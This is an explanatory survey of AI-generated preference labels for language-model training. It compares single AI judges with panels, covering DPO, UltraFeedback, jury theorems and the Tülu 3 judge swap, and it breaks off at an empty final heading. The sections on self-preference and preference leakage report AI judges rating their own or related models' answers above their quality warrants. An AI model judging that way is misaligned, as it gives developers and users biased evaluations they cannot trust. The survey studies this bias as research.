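# Preference labels from several AI models or from one: whether diverse AI feedback improves alignment

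## How AI preference labels are made, and where diversity can enter

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels late in a language model's training to make its answers more helpful, safer or closer to what users want. People made the first labels, but other language models now make most of those in the popular public datasets, and usually one model labels a whole dataset. Researchers disagree about whether labels from several different models would represent more of what people prefer, and whether a model trained on them would then do better on tests of helpfulness, safety, knowledge or fit with human preferences.

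### From a prompt to a preference pair

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually learns to imitate written examples of good answers. These examples are expensive, and qualities like tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore use preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

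The survey takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The person comparing the answers chose GPT-4's. The preference pair records only that choice, and the reason may have been the correct name, the caution or the fuller wording.

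To make a preference pair, a developer collects prompts, one or more models write candidate responses, a model acting as the judge compares or scores them, and a rule uses the results to label one response "chosen" and another "rejected". The judge may be a general language model prompted with instructions, or a reward model, which is trained on earlier preference pairs to give a response a single score. Two or more judges that label the same items form a panel.

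### What training does with a pair

Most methods rest on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for how good $y$ is as an answer to $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward for $y_1$ is one point higher, and to 95% if it is three points higher. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so we can learn only differences in reward from preference labels.

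The older way to use the pairs has two stages. A developer fits a reward model, choosing the $r$ that makes the observed labels as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the trained model (the one being aligned, as distinct from the judge) towards responses with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Under that penalty the best possible trained model has a known form, and one can read the reward back from it. The reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become since the start, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, the quantity that training tries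 to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model writes $y$ in answer to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$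 the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63.

Two features of this loss matter for the choice of judges. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair changes the model more the further the model is from ordering it as labeled. A mistaken label therefore has the most effect on pairs that the model has otherwise learned to order correctly. The loss also doesn't account for doubt about a label or for how much better one response is than the other, so it treats a pair on which five judges would agree the same as one on which they would split three to two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey, lists variants that address this, including one that assumes a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Other variants, such as SimPO, change the formula for different reasons and use the same kind of pairs.

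### From human labels to AI labels

The earliest documented large-scale use of AI labels is *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic. The paper kept human labels for helpfulness, with 135,296 comparisons, and used a language model to label 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The model received a conversation, two responses as options A and B, and one written principle, such as an instruction to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The label consisted of the probabilities the model gave to A and B, such as 70% and 30%. These graded labels gave much better results than all-or-nothing ones, except where the model reasoned step by step first. The paper also named the general method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

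*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels directly with human ones, which Anthropic's experiment had not done. The researchers trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then used each to train a smaller model. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained with AI labels to a baseline without preference training in 71% of comparisons, against 73% for the model trained with human labels. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the harmlessness test, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless with AI labels, against 76% with human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

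In the same experiments, larger judges agreed with human labels more often. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed 78.0% of the time, a smaller version 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. The smaller versions also had more position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of the order in which the two appear. Lee and colleagues reduced this bias by asking about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaging the results.

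### UltraFeedback: seventeen writers and one judge

The UltraFeedback dataset set the pattern for public AI feedback. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets, covering open-ended chat, factual traps and standard language tasks. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Each of the four wrote a response, giving about 256,000 responses in total. They also added a randomly drawn principle to each model's instructions to vary its behaviour further.

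The pool of models that write the responses includes strong and weak members of the same family, so that similar prose appears at different levels of quality. If every good response came from one family, a reward model could learn to reward that family's style instead of quality.

GPT-4 then saw the four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A written guide described what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to give a rationale with its scores. A widely known method for turning these scores into pairs comes from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). It averages the four scores, marks the response with the highest mean as chosen, and takes one of the other three at random as rejected. Always rejecting the worst response would have made the pairs easier and less varied. A model with 7 billion parameters,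 trained on these pairs with DPO, outscored a chat model ten times its size on one common benchmark.

In UltraFeedback, 17 models wrote the responses, but GPT-4, one of the 17, gave every score. The scores therefore reflect one model's judgement, however varied the responses are. Since four of the 17 models were drawn for each prompt, GPT-4 would have scored its own response on roughly a quarter of the prompts. Tunstall and colleagues describe this data as feedback from "an ensemble of teacher models", but the ensemble consists of the models that wrote the responses.

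### Why one judge became the usual choice

Price explains the move from human labelers to AI models, but it does not explain well the choice of one model over several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of a human label at about a dollar or more as of 2026, and that of a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. Labels from a panel of five such models would therefore still cost less than five cents per item.

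Quality was probably a stronger reason to use a single judge. If larger models agree more closely with people, a developer with access to the strongest model has a reason to use it for every label, and in 2023 GPT-4 had few rivals. Using one judge also keeps the scoring standard consistent. Cui and colleagues put four responses into each request so that the scores would be comparable. Before combining scores from several judges, a developer must decide whether a 4 from one means the same as a 4 from another.

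Researchers also reuse existing labelled datasets out of habit. For example, in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) still trained on UltraFeedback with its original GPT-4 labels. According to the textbook, most popular datasets for this kind of training now follow the same design, in which a leading model rates the outputs of others.

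AI labels are convenient but prone to systematic error. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. A tired annotator's mistakes are scattered and partly cancel out. But a model that tends to pick long answers, or answers resembling its own, does so throughout the dataset, and the model trained on those labels can learn the same bias.

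### Where diversity can enter

Papers use the word "diverse" for at least five different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The prompts can vary, as they do in UltraFeedback, so that training covers more subjects and kinds of request. The models that write the responses can vary too, though practice has diverged since 2023. According to the textbook, the Tülu 3 project found in 2024 that some responses should come from the model being trained. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 later used pairs in which a large Qwen 3 model wrote every chosen response and a very small model of the same family wrote every rejected one. This method relies on the quality gap between the two models rather than on a varied set of writers.

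Diversity can also enter through the judges. An early example is *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback. It used 13 artificial annotators, made by combining different language models with different prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The aim was to test training methods on a realistic stand-in for a crowd of people, inconsistencies included, rather than to find out whether 13 judges label better than one.

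A single judge can also be given different criteria or different personas (instructions to judge as a certain kind of person would). *Constitutional AI* used 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. It reports the impression that the resulting reward model behaved more robustly than with a single principle, but gives no measurement. A simpler method is to ask the same judge several times and average its answers, but the results conflict. *Constitutional AI* found a small gain in accuracy from averaging five chains of reasoning, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that such averaging lowered agreement with people.

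Finally, the kind of feedback can vary. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, combined three kinds. They took 30,000 prompts in question answering, dialogue and summarisation, had the open model Vicuna-7B answer each, and sorted the prompts into three equal groups by how uncertain the model was about its answer. For the least uncertain group, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a critique and Vicuna revised its answer. For the middle group, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the answer. For the most uncertain group, GPT-3.5-turbo chose between two answers from Vicuna. They turned all three kinds of feedback into preference pairs, with the revised or rewritten text as the chosen response in the first two groups.

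GPT-4 gave the model trained on this mixture with DPO an average score of 4.16 on a five-point scale, against 3.78 for a model trained on preferences alone. Human evaluators preferred it in 51% of comparisons and the preference-only model in 19%, and rated the rest as ties. The gain came from matching the kind of feedback to the prompt, not from variety itself. When Yu and colleagues assigned the three kinds of feedback at random, the score was 3.69, and when they used all three on every prompt, it was 3.59, both below the score for preferences alone.

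GPT-3.5-turbo supplied all the feedback, so this doesn't test a panel of models, despite the title, and any bias in GPT-3.5-turbo's judgement could affect all three kinds of feedback. GPT-4 only graded the results. The source of the chosen responses also varied a little, with GPT-3.5-turbo writing them in the middle group and Vicuna in the other two.

### Fewer errors and broader coverage

Using several judges might bring two distinct benefits. The first is fewer errors. In some pairs, such as the one about South Africa's president, one response is factually better, and a judge that picks the other is wrong. When Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate the model they had trained, GPT-4 gave the model more losses on coding, mathematics and logic than human evaluators did. An expert then worked out the right answers, and the corrected results closely matched the human verdicts. A second judge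 with different weaknesses might have caught some of GPT-4's mistakes.

The other benefit is coverage, meaning how much of the range of human preferences on an item the labels represent. Suppose a user asks for something harmful. One response refuses in a single line, and the other declines but explains the problem with the request. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told its human evaluators to prefer responses that explain, and the researchers suspect that this instruction changed their models' harmlessness scores relative to an earlier study. Neither style is objectively correct. If 60% of people prefer one and 40% prefer the other, a label that names a single winner leaves out the minority's preference, however competent the judge.

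Liu and colleagues discuss models of labellers that make the difference precise. In the first kind, all labellers share one reward, and labeller $j$ has only a reliability $\lambda_j$:

$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\lambda_j\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

In the second, each labeller or group has a reward of its own:

$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_j(x,y_1) - r_j(x,y_2)\big)$$

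If the first formula holds, everyone shares a single $r$, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and pooling judges brings the labels closer to it, provided that the judges do not all make the same mistakes. If the second holds, there is no shared $r$. A majority label, the one given by more than half of a panel, then reflects what the largest group prefers, and more votes only make it do so more reliably.

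Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. It agreed with their majority vote 68.6% of the time, which the researchers read as a sign that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences. This is evidence of accuracy if the majority is the target, but not of coverage, because a judge could match the majority on every pair and never represent the student who dissented.

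Researchers have reached three conclusions about how to label preferences. Advocates of several judges expect different models to make different mistakes and favour different answers, so that a panel's labels contain fewer errors and perhaps cover more preferences. Advocates of one good judge argue that the strongest available model labels better than a panel that includes weaker ones, and that improving other steps, such as the choice of responses, helps more. Others would keep disagreements among judges or among people in the labels, because training can use that information.

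## The case for several judges

A single judge's biases affect all its labels. Advocates of a panel argue that models from different developers, trained on different data, should have different biases. A vote would then remove much of each judge's individual bias and keep the judgments they share. If those shared judgments mostly reflect an ability to tell good answers from bad ones, the panel's labels will contain fewer errors than any single member's.

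### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave this argument an exact form in 1785. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of judges each choose between two answers, one of which is right, and that each judge is right with probability $p$. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Condorcet's jury theorem requires that each judge be right more than half the time and that the judges err independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the probability $P_n$ that the majority of $n$ judges is right rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$ of items, and exactly two are right on $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 38.4\%$. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which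 reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. With five such judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Either condition can fail. Three judges that always make the same mistakes are no better than one, so the panel stays at 80%. Real panels fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and where a given panel falls has to be measured. The accuracy condition can also fail on one kind of item even when every judge is good overall. Suppose all three favour longer answers, and each is right only 40% of the time when the shorter answer is better. On those pairs the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

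The simple form of the theorem also assumes that the judges are equally accurate. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. The two weaker judges overturn the strong judge's correct verdict on 8.1% of items and correct its wrong verdict on only 4.9%. A simple majority doesn't pass 90% until six of these weaker judges vote alongside the strong one.

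Weighting the votes can help, but it doesn't in this example. With independent judges, the best weight for each vote is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 for the strong judge and 0.85 for each weak one. The two weak votes add up to only 1.69, so the strong judge always decides. The case for a panel is therefore strongest when several judges are about equally good and none is far ahead.

### Self-preference

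The best-studied fault that a panel might correct is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality warrants. A judge can do this without identifying which text is its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges give higher ratings to text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, but also other writing in a similar style.

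Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be the better one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared only answers of about equal quality. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of ten, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each model then chose between its own answer and another model's, once in each order. The researchers measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline, the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

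The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against 42%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Even among the 13 models that could reliably tell good answers from bad ones, six favoured their own by a clear margin. These figures assume that the two scoring models correctly judged which answers were equal in quality. Yang and colleagues also note that they could not fully separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text by models in the same family.

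Other studies also found the bias but differ on which models have it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less of it in larger models, and found that it was present after pretraining, before any preference training. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. The bias was about 8% smaller when judges could see which models had written the answers, so hiding the names did not help.

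The effect does not appear everywhere. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used three leading models to judge responses, including the models' own. It found no strong tendency for judges to pass their own family's answers more often. This may be because style matters less in judging child safety than in judging open-ended chat. In the same test, weighting the judges' votes instead of counting them equally raised the panel's agreement score with human annotators from 0.50 to 0.55.

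### Whether the biases cancel

A panel needs judges whose biases run in opposite directions. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer questions and judge one another's answers, then used each judge's verdicts to compute an Elo rating for every model, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess. On a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, GPT-4o rated itself 38% below the average rating it got from the other judges, while the small model GLM-4-flash rated itself 90% above. On a second set of 100 prompts, the deviations ranged from −21% to +56%.

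People had also labelled the second set, so the researchers could check the ratings against human preferences. A single judge's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.65 on average, while the average of all ten judges' ratings correlated at 0.89. This is good evidence that averaging judges' ratings cancels much of their bias when ranking models, but weaker evidence that the same holds for preference labels, because a rating pools many comparisons and each label comes from a single comparison. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a liking for wordy answers, their consensus will contain it.

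Their own method, UDA, shows why agreement between judges is a poor substitute for accuracy. It trains a small neural network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the panel's average. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles what the judge would have written. The adjustment raised the average correlation between a single judge's ratings and people's from 0.65 to 0.81, still lower than the correlation from simply averaging ten judges' ratings. When the researchers removed the information about resemblance, the judges agreed with one another even more, but the correlation with people fell to 0.51. They trained only this network, so they did not test whether a language model learns better from the panel's verdicts.

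Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to get opposite biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, whether or not the judge and the model belonged to the same family.

### Preference leakage

When a model such as GPT-4o writes the training examples for a smaller model, the smaller model picks up some of the larger model's style, and the larger model may overrate its answers when later used as a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

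The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate copy of a small model to imitate each large model's responses, then had all three large models, the teachers, judge contests between the small ones, the students. The leakage score for two students is based on how far each one's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two students' teachers. For example, a student that wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher judges has an average of 50%. Its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that average, because 60 is 20% more than 50. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

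With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero. A larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave a similar pattern. The closer the judge was to the teacher, the larger the effect, as Li and colleagues found with the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Relation between judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
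|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges were little better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, so they were probably responding to style without identifying its source. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

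One variant is closer to how developers use preference labels. The students first learned from human-written text. GPT-4o or Gemini then only chose between two responses to each prompt, and the students trained on those choices with DPO. The score was 5.2%, much lower than with imitation, but it suggests that a judge's preferences can pass to a student through labels alone.

If GPT-4o both labels the data and grades the trained model, the grade is likely to be somewhat too high, which matters for any comparison between one judge and several. A panel reduces each judge's influence on the labels. But if the panel includes a model from every major developer, no unrelated model is left to grade the result, and the researchers would need human evaluators or tests with checkable answers.

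### Three small judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in favour of panels. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes one of the judges. Their panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all fairly small and cheap models. They compared it mainly with GPT-4 alone, the usual judge at the time.

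Five of the six datasets were question-answering tasks. Each judge saw a question, a correct reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The panel's members then voted on the verdict. For the sixth dataset, drawn from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, judges compared two responses, and the panel averaged their scores.

Verga and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

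$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which judge and human agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The results on three of the datasets were as follows:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
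| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three, but so did Haiku and GPT-3.5 on their own, and Command R did on two. The panel led its best member by at most 0.014 and trailed it slightly on HotpotQA. On two sets of harder questions, which required several searches, the panel scored 0.896 and 0.871, while its best member scored 0.898 and 0.886. The experiment therefore doesn't show weak judges combining to beat a strong one. GPT-4 was a weak judge on this task, perhaps because it drew on its own knowledge instead of just matching the answer to a reference.

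The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to overthink the task and made some smaller changes to the prompt, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered the panel's kappa to 0.699, mostly because GPT-3.5 handled it badly. Prompts are harder to tune for a panel than for one judge because they have to suit every member.

The results on Chatbot Arena are more favourable to the panel and closer to preference labelling. The panel's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, against 0.883 for the best single member and 0.817 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth. The panel cost $1.25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.25 per million of output, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. It was cheaper because it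 used small models, and a panel of the strongest models would cost more than any one of them. Verga and colleagues used the panel's verdicts only to evaluate models, not to train them.

### Combining judges with a preference graph

Voting on each pair separately can produce contradictions. A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no best answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, asked GPT-4o to compare ten answers to each of a set of problems. It contradicted itself in this way on 64% of the programming problems and 38% of the mathematics problems. Their method, PGED, pools several judges and then removes the contradictions:

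1. Each judge compares the candidate answers in pairs. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the better answer to the worse.
2. The method adds the judges' arrows together, so that an arrow backed by three judges has a weight of 3.
3. It looks for an order of the answers that leaves as little weight as possible on arrows pointing the wrong way, and deletes those arrows. Finding the best order is too slow for large sets, so a quick approximate procedure does this step.
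4. It ranks each answer by how many others one can reach from it by following the remaining arrows.

Suppose three judges all prefer A to B and B to C, but two of them prefer C to A. Deleting the arrow from C to A removes the contradiction and discards the least weight, 2. The final order is A, B, C, even though a majority preferred C to A, because that preference conflicts with two unanimous ones.

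Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the true order with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. Like Condorcet's, their proof assumes that the judges err independently and that each gets a given comparison wrong less than half the time.

In a test of PGED, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and three models of seven or eight billion parameters were used to pick the best. Across five benchmarks, the answers PGED selected scored 56.98 on average, compared with 53.07 when Qwen2-72B judged its own answers. A majority vote of the three small judges scored 53.73, only slightly better than the large judge. Removing contradictions from the large judge's verdicts raised its score to 55.02. About half of PGED's lead over the large judge therefore came from removing contradictions, which also works with a single judge, and the rest came from using a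 panel.

Hu and colleagues had another Qwen model write eight responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to imitate the response that PGED ranked first. A reward model scored the trained models on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama 2 averaged 68.72 when trained on PGED's choices, 66.56 on randomly chosen responses, and 66.40 on responses chosen by ContraSolver, another method for removing contradictions, which used Qwen2-72B as its only judge. Mistral averaged 66.61, 61.11 and 62.05, respectively.

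These results are encouraging for panels, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of judges, because the panel and the single judge used different procedures. The models also learned only by imitating good responses, with no rejected ones for comparison, so the experiment provides little evidence about preference pairs. Experiments that train models on consensus labels provide more direct evidence.

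### Judge, jury or debate

Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, compared three ways to label a preference dataset, using six models from the Llama, Gemma and GPT families. In the first, a single judge saw both responses to a question and gave each a score out of ten. In the second, a jury of two to six models scored the responses separately, and the researchers pooled their verdicts. They tested all 57 possible juries. In the third, one model played three personas, a psychologist, a member of the public and a critic, who debated the scores before voting.

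The table gives each method's kappa with human labels on three datasets.

| Method | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best jury on FairEval: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models | 0.428 | 0.604 | 0.395 |
| Best jury on PandaLM: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 27B | 0.396 | 0.673 | 0.400 |
| Best jury on MT-Bench: GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.273 | 0.636 | 0.429 |
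| Debate with GPT-4o | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |

Juries did best on two of the three datasets, but a different jury won each time, and the winner on one dataset did worse than GPT-4o alone on at least one other. The comparison also favors the juries, because the best of 57 will look good partly by luck, especially on FairEval, which has only 80 items. A developer with no human labels to check against would not know which jury to pick.

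Arif and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their only judge because it was more consistent across datasets and cheaper to run than a jury. It also would not be judging its own work, since Llama and Gemma models would write the responses. Llama 3.1 8B drafted responses and revised them after comments from Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o then marked the best of three versions as accepted and the other two as rejected. The researchers published the resulting datasets but trained no model on them.

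## The case for one good judge

Advocates of a single judge accept that judges have biases, but argue that once a judge is capable enough, replacing it with another capable judge produces nearly the same trained model. If so, a panel would add little, and developers would gain more by improving the prompts and responses.

### The Tülu 3 judge swap

The best-known evidence comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI that followed the UltraFeedback method with newer models. To choose a judge, the researchers had five models label the same 10,000 random prompts and responses from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate model on each set of labels with DPO and tested it on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the average over all 12 and the scores on five of them.

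| Judge | Average | Coding (HumanEval+) | Reading (DROP) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 80.7 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 80.8 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 79.4 | 62.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 79.8 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 21.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 81.4 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 18.6 | 62.2 |

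The averages differ by at most 0.7 points. On individual benchmarks, the spread ranges from 0.3 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall, to 2.9 on AlpacaEval 2. No judge was best on every benchmark, and Llama 3.1 70B, which had the lowest average, produced the best score on HumanEval+. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, price and speed.

Some of the spread is probably chance. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the earlier imitation stage with five random seeds, the averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, so the gaps between the top three judges mean little. But the 0.7-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B is not trivial, because preference training moves these averages only slightly. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, the best DPO settings raised an early version of the model from 55.7 to 57.3. If the judge comparison started from a similar model, the gap between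 those two judges is over two-fifths the size of that gain.

The experiment also didn't compare one judge with several, since nobody trained a model on the five judges' pooled labels. OpenAI made three of the judges and Meta the other two, so the five may share many biases, and a model from a third developer might have labelled quite differently. Most of the benchmarks check for correct answers, so they can't measure coverage, and a model that learned the tastes of only one group of users could score just as well on mathematics.

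Advocates of one judge have a good reply about label accuracy, though it doesn't extend to coverage. If replacing the weakest of these judges with the strongest adds only 0.7 points, then better labels have little effect on these tests. A panel might label more accurately than its best member, but probably not by more than GPT-4o improves on Llama 3.1 70B. Pooling would then add less than a point on these benchmarks, at least with 10,000 prompts.

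### Different labels, similar averages

Judges' labels can differ even when the averages are similar. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made preference pairs without a judge by assuming that the larger of two models gives the better response. For each prompt, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected response. When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, it agreed with that assumption on 80.5% of them.

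The two sets of labels differed on about one pair in five, but the models trained on them averaged 63.4 with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o, up from 57.2 before preference training. Scores on individual tests differed more. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.4 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the one trained on the size rule's labels scored 57.7. The size rule's model did better on the mathematics benchmark MATH, scoring 42.6 to the other model's 40.6.

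Geng and colleagues give a mathematical reason why such a crude rule can work. They study a simple classifier that labels each point $x$ as 0 or 1, where the vector $\theta^*$ describes the correct rule. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, also label each point, and training moves the classifier towards the first teacher's label $y_c$ and away from the second's, $y_r$. If the points follow a standard normal distribution, the average step is

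$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c - y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

This step's component towards the correct rule $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the first and second teachers make with $\theta^*$. The component is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are poor and many individual labels are wrong. The classifier can still get worse if the teachers' errors reinforce its own, but the paper shows that this is rare when there are many dimensions.

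Scattered errors in the labels therefore do limited harm, but a model can still learn a consistent bias from them. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained with the size rule, and Geng and colleagues suspect the cause was GPT-4o's tendency to favor long responses.

If a rule based on model size does as well as GPT-4o without using the text, a panel can hardly do much better on the same tests. But tests that barely separate GPT-4o from such a rule are also a poor way to find out whether a panel's labels are better.

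### AIR: labels, prompts and response pairs

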